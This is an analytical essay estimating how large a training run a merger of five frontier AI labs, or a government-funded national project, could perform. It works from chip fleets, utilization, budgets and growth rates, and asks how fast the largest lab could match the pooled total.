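GPT-5 is the most striking case because OpenAI's fleet and its flagship run moved in opposite directions. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the fleet grew about fourfold, again assuming smooth growth. OpenAI's research compute budget also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while the whole effort of developing it, experiments included, probably used more. (The entry of less than 10 days assumes similar utilization for the two models. GPT-5's heavier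 use of reinforcement learning may have lowered it.)

No public estimate of this kind seems to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The labs now have far more chips and rarely disclose what they use for training, so larger runs may well have taken place since.

The companies' recent financial documents don't show how much of their research compute goes into one training run. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving. For scale, a run that cost as much as Grok 4 would have taken about 8% of the roughly $5.9 billion that didn't go to serving users in the first half of 2026.

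OpenAI's leaked accounts are no more specific. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that $10.6 billion of the company's 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft. If most of that was for computing, OpenAI's research compute cost more than the roughly $8 billion implied by an even split with inference, and any given run would then be a smaller share of the research budget.

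*xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus puts Colossus 1 and 2 together at about a gigawatt and describes both as used for Grok's training and inference. According to the investor Tunguz, SpaceX also claims to have deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". That claim is about what the hardware might do and doesn't show how much of the gigawatt has ever been used on one model.

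### Why labs don't train on everything they have

On this evidence, we can't predict how large a run a developer will do from how many chips it has. OpenAI could have trained something larger than GPT-5 and chose not to. If the reasons for that choice would also apply to a merged project, giving it more chips might mostly lead to more experiments.

The main reason in 2025 was that post-training could now improve a model with much less compute. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found reinforcement learning methods that produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

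Epoch AI illustrates the difference with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the first sum costs another $400 million, and tripling the second costs another $4 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods also let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, so that $22 million did the work of $202 million. (The $200 million is presumably just for illustration, since the same article puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.)

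Labs can't rely on scaling post-training alone for long. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, labs can keep scaling only by making the whole run larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the forecast is untested. If it was right, the small runs of 2025 are a poor guide to what a merged project would want to do now.

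The case for using compute on experiments looks more likely to last. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but observers didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked the improved algorithms its competitors had found through experiments. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Behemoth also didn't clearly outperform competing labs' best models. These two disappointing models help explain why a lab would rather find a better training method before a large run, though they don't prove that large runs are wasteful, since the companies differed in many other ways.

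Demand for experiments may also be growing. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day and are running more experiments. If agents write the code, chips to run it on become scarcer relative to ideas. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in agent use and experiments.

OpenAI was also short of time. It could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 or pre-trained a larger model, but reinforcement learning on a large model takes more time and compute, and the data for it takes time to design and collect. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected a "GPT-5" since late 2023. A merged project would face less of this commercial pressure and could wait longer for a large run to finish, although a race with China might restore the pressure.

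Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 and probably more. He told Transformer that using around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He didn't expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

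SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic rather than keeping them all for its own use. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the original contract at $15 billion a year, more than the $12.7 billion SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. At such prices, SpaceX would give up a lot of revenue if it used every chip to train the next Grok.

Large models also cost more to serve. This may have encouraged OpenAI to keep GPT-5 small, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much it mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then "distilled" it, which means using its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one. A government project that wanted one very capable model for a few important tasks could largely ignore the cost of serving millions of people.

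Some of the limits were physical. In late 2025, Colossus was thought to be the only single site large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The other labs would have had to link several data centers, which is less efficient. Extra chips at other sites don't remove this obstacle.

A lab can also enlarge a run without more chips by letting it continue for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A simple model shows why. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date, and the developer is stuck with the chips and algorithms available when it starts. A run of length *L* then benefits from more training time but starts with older technology, so what it achieves is proportional to

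*L* × e^(−*gL*)

where *g* is the rate of technical progress. This is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year. The best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of about 6 to 14 months. GPT-4.5 took three to five and a half months, so OpenAI had some room to extend the run. But the limit depends on how fast technology improves, and it would be much the same for a merged project with several times as many chips.

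Security concerns can delay a training run even when the chips are ready. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A merged project would have more to protect, and spreading its largest run across many companies' sites would give it more places to secure.

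## How large a training run could the pooled labs do?

With a chip count for each lab, the run-size formula gives an actual number of operations. Suppose OpenAI had put every chip it was using at the end of 2025 on one run for 100 days:

1.74 million H100e × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 35% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP

The five labs' 6.13 million H100e would have performed about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time. Compared with Grok 4's training run, the largest known, OpenAI's run would have been about ten times as large and the pooled labs' run about 37 times as large.

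Each H100e contributes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, DeepMind alone could have done a run of 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, Anthropic 3.6 × 10^27, Meta's lab 3.0 × 10^27 and SpaceXAI 1.9 × 10^27.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed. Applying it to every H100e assumes that TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips slow down by the same factor at 16 bits. A developer could double the total by training at 8 bits, which Berg and Ho assume a national project would do.

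The 35% utilization is a round number we assumed. It is slightly below Berg and Ho's 40% and at the top of the range that Denain and Wu use for most training. For a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, even 20% may be too high.

A 100-day training run is near the short end of the estimated range for GPT-4.5. A run of 8.6 months, the most efficient length in the simple model of technical progress, would do 2.6 times as much computation as a 100-day run.

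The calculation also leaves out any chips added after the run starts. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so after 100 days the company would have had almost 50% more. Adding the new chips as they arrived would have made the run about 20% larger.

| Assumption changed | OpenAI's whole fleet, FLOP | Five labs' whole fleet, FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
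| None | 5.2 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 3.5 |
| Both train at 8 bits | 1.0 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 3.5 |
| Both reach 40% utilization | 6.0 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 3.5 |
| Both reach only 20% utilization | 3.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 3.5 |
| Both train for 8.6 months | 1.4 × 10^28 | 4.8 × 10^28 | 3.5 |
| Only the pool's utilization falls, to 25% | 5.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2.5 |

The absolute sizes are therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction, but most of that uncertainty affects the pool and OpenAI equally, so it cancels out in the ratio between them.

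All these figures assume that one training run can use chips of different makes at different sites, which favors the claim that pooling helps. The chips in a large run must exchange results constantly, but the labs' Nvidia GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips depend on different software and sit in data centers far apart.

If only the Nvidia chips can work together, we estimate that the labs' pooled computing power falls to between 2.0 and 2.4 times OpenAI's. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet is almost entirely Nvidia, and SpaceXAI's two main sites are too. Nvidia chips make up about a quarter of Google's fleet and four-fifths of Meta's. If each lab has the same mix as its parent company, and the chips Meta rents are also Nvidia's, these four labs have about 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Anthropic has at most another 0.65 million, because the rest of its fleet is Trainium.

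### Merging and reallocating

For the pool's run to be ten times as large as OpenAI's, the pool and OpenAI have to use different shares of their chips. The table compares several combinations, all assuming a 100-day run at 35% utilization. The gain is the product of the last two columns.

| Share of the pool's chips | Share of OpenAI's chips | Pool's run, FLOP | OpenAI's run, FLOP | Gain | From merging | From reallocation |
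|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9.2 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 25% | 1.5 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.5 × 10^28 | 4.2 × 10^27 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.8 × 10^28 | 5.2 × 10^27 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

If a merged project used 80% of its chips and OpenAI alone used 25% of its own, the merged project's training run would be more than ten times as large as OpenAI's. The ratio in the row above is only seven, even though the merged run there is larger, because OpenAI's run is twice as large in that row.

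A tenfold gain requires the pool to use at least 2.8 times as large a share of its chips as OpenAI does. OpenAI can therefore use no more than 35% of its own chips if the pool uses all of its chips, or 28% if the pool uses 80%.

Those values are not absurd for OpenAI. GPT-4.5 used nearly a third of OpenAI's fleet, so a merged project using all the labs' chips could have done a run about 11 times as large. GPT-5 probably needed less than a tenth of the fleet for 100 days, and the pooled labs could do a run ten times as large with little more than a quarter of their chips. But OpenAI could also have done a run that large with its own fleet, so the GPT-5 comparison mostly reflects how little of its fleet OpenAI chose to use.

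Without merging with the other labs, OpenAI could raise the share of its chips used for a single training run from 25% to 80%. Its run would then grow to 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly as large as the 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP run that the merged project could do with 25% of its chips.

Google could go further by putting all of its roughly 3.4 million running H100e on one training run, which would reach 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP, more than half of what the five labs could do together. This would seriously disrupt its products and cloud contracts, but Google wouldn't have to merge with anyone.

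The shares in the table also differ in what a developer would have to give up. For OpenAI, 25% of the fleet is half of its research compute and 50% is all of it, so a run using 50% would stop every experiment but not affect customers. A run using 80% of the pool would need 4.9 million H100e, but the five labs used only 3.5 to 4.0 million to develop models. The project would therefore have to stop all experiments and also take about half the chips that serve customers and products.

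### Duplicate experiments

Merging would let the labs drop the experiments that several of them duplicate and reallocate that computing power, which no lab can do alone. This gain would therefore count as a benefit of merging, and it is worth estimating, even roughly.

Suppose every lab splits its research compute evenly between its main training run and experiments. OpenAI then has 0.44 million H100e for each. If the other labs' experiments all duplicate OpenAI's, the merged project needs only 0.44 million H100e for experiments. It can use the remaining 3.1 to 3.6 million for a training run about seven to eight times as large as OpenAI's, without reducing the compute that serves customers. If only half of the other labs' experimental work is duplicated, the run is 5.5 to 6.5 times as large as OpenAI's.

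These results favor merging more than the plain ratio of 3.5 does, but complete duplication is an extreme assumption. The labs have different architectures, data and products, and a second experiment is useful partly because it checks the first. The estimate also assumes that a run seven times as large needs no more preparation than OpenAI's own run would have.

Berg and Ho give a reason to doubt that. The smaller experiments and trial runs that precede a large run take time no matter how many chips are available. They suggest this may be part of why GPT-4.5's training took more time and human effort than expected. A pool that used its whole fleet would attempt a run 37 times as large as the largest known one. At the usual growth rate of fourfold a year, developers take about two and a half years to scale up that much, and they train several models along the way from which they learn what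 breaks.

### What a national budget would buy

A government could also add chips to the pool. Berg and Ho give the most explicit estimate of what government money would buy, but the national project they describe also pools private compute.

They start with two historical budgets. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP, or $122 billion a year in today's economy. The Apollo program's peak was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. They then suppose that the government spends the larger amount every year for three years. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar at 16 bits, and they expect this to improve by a factor of 1.3 a year. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware:

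0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

Running all of this hardware for 100 days at 40% utilization gives 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP. Berg and Ho assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the result to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The Manhattan Project's budget would buy half as much computation.

The Apollo budget would buy about 17 million H100e of chips, which is 2.8 times the five labs' combined fleet at the end of 2025 and almost exactly ten times OpenAI's. But the project would need until the end of 2027 to buy the chips, and OpenAI's fleet would be much larger by then.

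Berg and Ho also estimate the project's hardware by extrapolating Nvidia's sales to US companies. They expect spending to average about $230 billion a year, which would buy 27 million H100e. They say this hardware could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but using the 40% utilization and 8-bit speed from their first method gives 1.8 × 10^29 instead. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10^29 lies between their two published results and is close to the corrected one.

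They conclude that a national project could put training about two years ahead of schedule. At fourfold growth a year, two years is a factor of 16, the only published figure of this kind well above ten. They estimate that consolidation accounts for a factor of 4 to 5, which leaves a factor of 3 to 4 for everything else.

Extra money can't explain much of the remainder, because US companies were already on course to spend roughly the same $244 billion a year on Nvidia's hardware. More of it probably comes from the assumption that the project would put all its hardware on a single run. Part may come from the switch to 8 bits, if the earlier runs used 16. A single lab could also put all its hardware on one run or switch to 8 bits.

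### What companies are spending now

Private spending has since grown far beyond the budget Berg and Ho imagined. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the latest guidance from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which together plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft from their October earnings reports.

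A national project funded at Apollo's level would spend $732 billion over three years, about what four companies plan to spend in one year.

The comparison overstates how much the companies spend on AI in the United States, because their capital spending also covers land, offices and warehouses, and some of it goes abroad. If only half of the roughly $730 billion went on AI hardware and data centers in the United States, that half would still be 1.5 times the Apollo budget for a year.

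A narrower measure gives a similar result. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related data center construction, computers and networking in the United States made up about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as Apollo at its peak. Epoch AI bases most of this estimate on national statistics and counts only computer spending above the earlier trend. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' quarterly spending rose by more than half between the first and third quarters. If US investment in AI infrastructure grew at the same rate, it passed 1.2% of GDP by the third quarter.

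The same is true of chips. The five hyperscalers together had 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If their fleets have since grown 2.6-fold to threefold a year, in line with the world total, they passed the Apollo calculation's 17 million by about March 2026 and the sales extrapolation's 27 million by August or September. Berg and Ho had expected the national project to reach these totals at the end of 2027.

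Even one company's spending may soon exceed the assumed budget. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. The planned amount is more than three times what the company expected to invest in 2026.

OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 GW as an example. Data centers of that capacity filled with Blackwell chips would hold about 14.5 million H100e, enough for a run of 8.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision and 35% utilization. OpenAI alone could then do a run nearly three-quarters as large as the national project's 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in the same year.

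### The case for state money and powers

A government might still be able to add something. No single lab can draw on a hyperscaler's whole budget, because the hyperscalers buy chips for cloud customers, advertising and several competing developers. A $244 billion budget for one project would be almost five times the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, although the comparison is loose because OpenAI rents its chips and the project would buy them.

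The companies may also be near the limit of what they can pay for. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports, citing a Reuters analysis, that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle put $556.9 billion into capital spending in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left after capital spending.

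In a November Bank of America survey cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. If private companies stopped buying, a government that doesn't need a commercial return could continue, and $244 billion a year would then matter much more than it does during a boom.

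The government's legal powers could matter more than its money. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply and that outside providers had delivered some capacity late. The Manhattan Project dealt with shortages by claiming the highest priority rating for its orders, and Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act similarly, mainly to get electricity. The government could put the AI project first in line for new gas turbines or requisition power from existing plants. They mention a 2.2 GW nuclear plant 128 miles by road from the data center in Abilene.

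Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho thought, which strengthens the argument for such powers. They estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that developers had newly planned for 2027. But they multiply the chips' power draw by the 40% utilization, which assumes that a chip working at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed draws only 40% of its peak power. The true draw is probably much closer to the peak. Without the 40% factor, their calculation gives 18.5 GW. Supplying that at Abilene would take about a tenth of all the generating capacity in Texas, on top of what the site already planned to use.

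### Could the money buy enough chips?

The main problem with relying on new money is the limited supply of chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it, so the US government can't simply order them to produce more.

If supply can't expand quickly, extra demand mostly raises prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out this effect, which is already visible in private budgets. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed one increase in its 2026 spending forecast to "expectations for higher component pricing". Epoch AI estimated in May that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

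Financing is also unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier labs' compute, according to an August 2026 case study of Anthropic by Campbell Hutcheson, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

If the merged project and OpenAI used the same share of their fleets, the project would have needed 17.4 million H100e for a tenfold gain at the end of 2025, which is 11.3 million more than the five labs had. Berg and Ho's figures imply a cost of about $56,000 per H100e, including about $45,000 for hardware, so the additional chips would have cost about $630 billion.

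Covering the project's shortfall would cost more as the labs grow. If OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, and the other labs' fleets grew as fast, the project would be short by 45 million H100e at the end of the year. Buying that much capacity would cost almost $2 trillion, even after a year of falling prices. The shortfall would also be more than twice the capacity of all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025.

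Taking chips from other buyers instead wouldn't increase the total supply, and it would amount to pooling far more than the five labs.

A lab could also buy new chips without a merger. At 2025 prices, one year of Apollo-level spending would have bought 4.3 million H100e. Together with the 1.74 million it was already using, OpenAI alone would have had about 6.1 million, as many as all five labs had together.

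## Is the gap between the largest firm and the total changing?

OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would match the five labs' combined December 2025 total of 6.1 million H100e in 11 months, without any government money. But the other labs are growing too, so the benefit of a merger depends on whether the largest lab grows faster than the rest.

Over any period, the combined-to-largest ratio changes by a factor of

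(growth of the combined total) ÷ (growth of the largest lab's compute)

The ratio falls if one lab pulls ahead and rises if the others catch up. If all the labs grow equally fast, it doesn't change.

### The labs' fleets in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI has estimated the labs' used compute for the end of 2024 as well as the end of 2025:

| Lab | End of 2024, H100e | 90% interval | End of 2025, million H100e | Growth |
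|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000 to 775,000 | 1.58 | 3.8-fold |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000 to 485,000 | 1.74 | 4.5-fold |
| Meta's lab | 248,000 | 124,000 to 480,000 | 1.00 | 4.0-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000 to 298,000 | 1.19 | 5.7-fold |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 203,000 | 171,000 to 237,000 | 0.62 | 3.0-fold |
| All five | 1,464,000 | | 6.13 | 4.2-fold |
| Combined-to-largest ratio | 3.5 | | 3.5 | |

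The labs' combined compute was 3.5 times the largest lab's in both 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI grew faster than the group. DeepMind was the largest lab in 2024, by the central estimates, and OpenAI overtook it in 2025. The largest lab's compute grew from 420,000 H100e (DeepMind) to 1.74 million (OpenAI), or 4.15-fold, almost exactly as fast as the total.

This is weak evidence that the ratio is stable, because the 2024 estimates are rougher than those for 2025. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind had between 25% and 75% of Google's 960,000 running H100e. It got that range by widening the one it used for 2025, and calls the result "a fairly unprincipled guess". If DeepMind were at the top of its interval, the 2024 ratio would be 2.3. If OpenAI had the 506,000 H100e implied by its cloud spending, the ratio would be 3.1.

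Anthropic's growth of 5.7-fold may be partly an artifact of switching methods. No one has published its power capacity for 2024, so Epoch AI used its spending instead. By the end of that year, Anthropic was probably spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 2025 estimate is based on power capacity. If Anthropic had only 42% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, in line with its share of spending, then its compute grew 3.5-fold and the ratio of the labs' combined compute to the largest lab's fell to 3.3.

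### Ownership since mid-2024

The ownership estimates go back slightly further, but the older ones aren't comparable with the newer ones. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) contains Epoch AI's first estimate, for mid-2024. Voronoi reproduces its totals of 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. Together, the four companies had 2.1 times as much computing power as Google alone.

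Epoch AI's revised estimates for the end of 2024 suggest that Google's lead grew in 2025, although it appears to have shrunk if the newer figures are compared with the older estimates. The revised estimates put Google at 1.36 million H100e, including 433,000 in Nvidia chips, and Meta at 829,000, including 603,000 in Nvidia chips. Scaling from their Nvidia chips by each company's share of Nvidia's 2024 sales gives Microsoft about 1.14 million and Amazon about 0.44 million. Together the four companies therefore had about 2.8 times Google's computing power at the end of 2024, compared with 2.6 times at the end of 2025.

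| Date | Edition | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2024 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| End of 2024 | 2026 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| End of 2025 | 2026 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(Companies' fleets are in million H100e.)

Google seems to have increased its lead slightly during 2025, as its share of the world's stock of AI chips rose from about 20% to 25%. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled that year, which implies about 6.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of the year.

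The two editions differ mainly in how they count Google's TPUs. For the older one, Epoch AI compared chips by their speed at 16 bits and relied on two research firms for the number of TPUs. One, SemiAnalysis, reported that Google had deployed millions of TPUs drawing over 1 GW, which Epoch AI converted to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. Epoch AI now compares chips at 8 bits. A chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 now counts for half as much, which probably affects older TPUs most. The older edition also left out AMD's chips and Amazon's own, which lowered Meta's and Amazon's totals.

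Voronoi describes 320,000 of Google's 1.24 million H100e as TPUs. This is probably a mistake, since The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reports that Epoch AI put the TPUs at 600,000 H100e or more. The 320,000 figure looks more like Google's Nvidia chips, because it is close to Amazon's total and the two companies bought similar amounts from Nvidia.

An outside analyst's estimate from November 2024 gives a ratio between those in the two editions. The analyst started from Meta's forecast that it would have 600,000 H100e by the end of the year and estimated that Microsoft would have 25% to 50% more. For Google, the analyst assumed twice as much spending on TPUs as on GPUs and estimated 1 to 1.5 million H100e. At the midpoints of these ranges, the three companies together had 2.1 times as much computing power as Google alone, compared with 1.9 times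 in the older edition and 2.4 times in the revised figures for the end of 2024.

The next ownership figures may bring another break in the series, because Epoch AI (2026) plans to revisit its assignment of every TPU to Google. Moving the chips sold to Anthropic out of Google's total would raise the ratio even if no firm's access to compute changed.

### What has happened in 2026

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's latest complete estimates for the five labs are for December 2025. Figures published since cover some labs much better than others.

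OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI infers that its capacity will more than triple. A simple calculation supports this. If a fleet grows smoothly over a year, its average size is

starting size × (growth − 1) ÷ ln(growth)

If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold from 1.74 million H100e, it would average 3.8 million over the year, and the company's $50 billion budget would pay for that at $1.52 per H100e-hour. With threefold growth, the average would be 3.2 million and the price $1.80 per hour. OpenAI paid about $1.70 in 2025, so its budget fits growth between threefold and fourfold.

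Anthropic has been catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending rose even faster within 2026, from about $3 billion in the first quarter.

Spending of $10 billion a quarter could rent about 2.2 million to 4 million H100e, depending on the hourly price. The low figure is based on $2.08 per H100e-hour, which is the 2025 contract price plus this year's 30% increase. The high figure is based on about $1.15, which is Anthropic's first-quarter spending per H100e-hour for the fleet it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have had 3.5 to 4.1 million in mid-August if its fleet was growing threefold to fourfold a year. Anthropic may therefore have nearly caught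 up with OpenAI, or it may still have had little more than half as much.

Revenue suggests that Anthropic is catching up. Its annualized revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye. That was probably more than OpenAI's roughly $40 billion, even allowing for the two companies' different accounting.

The main clue to DeepMind's growth is Google's supply of TPUs. Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose only about 65%, to 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. If first-quarter shipments matched the previous quarter's 976,000 H100e, the world's stock of TPUs roughly doubled in nine months, from 3.7 million to 7.7 million H100e. That is a rate of about 2.6-fold a year, and some of those chips are going to Anthropic.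 DeepMind would have needed a larger share of Google's fleet to grow as fast as OpenAI.

SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-year. After it rented out Colossus 1, about 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceXAI, and later rentals may have cut that to about 0.8 million. No comparable figure is available for Meta's lab.

### Two cases for the end of 2026

Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI reaches 5.5 GW and everything it adds is as efficient as a Blackwell, it will have

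1.74 million + (3,550 MW × 1,210 H100e) ≈ 6.0 million H100e

The same calculation gives Anthropic about 6.2 million, so if the two labs are level, each would have roughly 6 million. Newer chips may be more efficient, and Epoch AI thinks the forecast implies about fourfold growth for the two labs, which would give OpenAI 7 million.

The first case below assumes this level race and a tripling of compute at DeepMind and Meta's lab, matching the growth of the world's stock in 2025. In the second, OpenAI's compute grows fourfold while Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta's lab double theirs. SpaceXAI has 0.8 million in both cases.

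| Lab | OpenAI and Anthropic level, million H100e | OpenAI alone in front, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Meta's lab | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 20.5 | 15.4 |
| Combined-to-largest ratio | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The ratio falls slightly in the first case, even though the top two labs are equal. Anthropic catches up with OpenAI, which raises the ratio, but both labs pull further ahead of the other three, which lowers it by slightly more. If OpenAI finished with 6 GW and Anthropic with 5, the ratio would be 3.1. It would pass 4 only if DeepMind and Meta's lab also reached about 6 million.

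In the spring, the case with a single leader looked more plausible. *Exclusive: OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* says OpenAI was using its lead to win over investors, and argues that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had acknowledged in February that his company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". Its spending has since more than tripled, so it has probably more than doubled its compute, and the single-leader case now looks too pessimistic about Anthropic.

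A lack of cash may not stop a smaller lab from catching up either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys more than 1 GW of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not cover. Anthropic could therefore get the chips without having the cash to buy them, largely because Broadcom, a supplier with a longer record, shared the risk.

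The investors release the money as the chips arrive, and about $24 billion is due by the summer of 2027. Much of that gigawatt will probably come too late to help Anthropic reach 5 or 6 GW this year.

SpaceXAI could also change the combined-to-largest ratio. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on Colossus in 2027, which would buy about 5 million H100e at Berg and Ho's cost of $56,000 each. The ratio would then depend heavily on how much of that computing power SpaceX kept for its own lab.

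### How quickly can the largest lab catch up with the pool?

The time the largest lab needs to reach the pooled total of a given date is

years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth)

With a ratio of 3.5, fourfold growth gives 0.9 years:

| Annual growth of the largest lab | Months to reach 3.5 times its starting compute | Months to reach 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 11 | 20 |
| Threefold | 14 | 25 |
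| 2.5-fold | 16 | 30 |
| Twofold | 22 | 40 |

The five labs had a combined 1.46 million H100e at the end of 2024. OpenAI passed that total on its own in 2025, in mid-November if it grew smoothly during the year. It would pass the five labs' end-2025 total of 6.13 million in late November 2026 if it grows fourfold a year, or in February 2027 if it grows threefold.

If the only goal were a single training run of a fixed size, a merger would probably not be worth the trouble, since the largest lab alone would have as much compute a year later as the merged labs have now. If the government took a year to negotiate the merger and get the different fleets working together, the run might start no sooner than OpenAI could have started it alone.

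But the pool grows as well. If all five labs keep growing their compute fourfold a year, a merged project will always have 3.5 times as much as the largest lab would have had alone. That would keep it 11 months ahead of where the lab would have been, close to the "about a year" Berg and Ho expect from consolidation. A government that wants to stay ahead of China would care more about this lasting lead than about how soon OpenAI could match today's pool.

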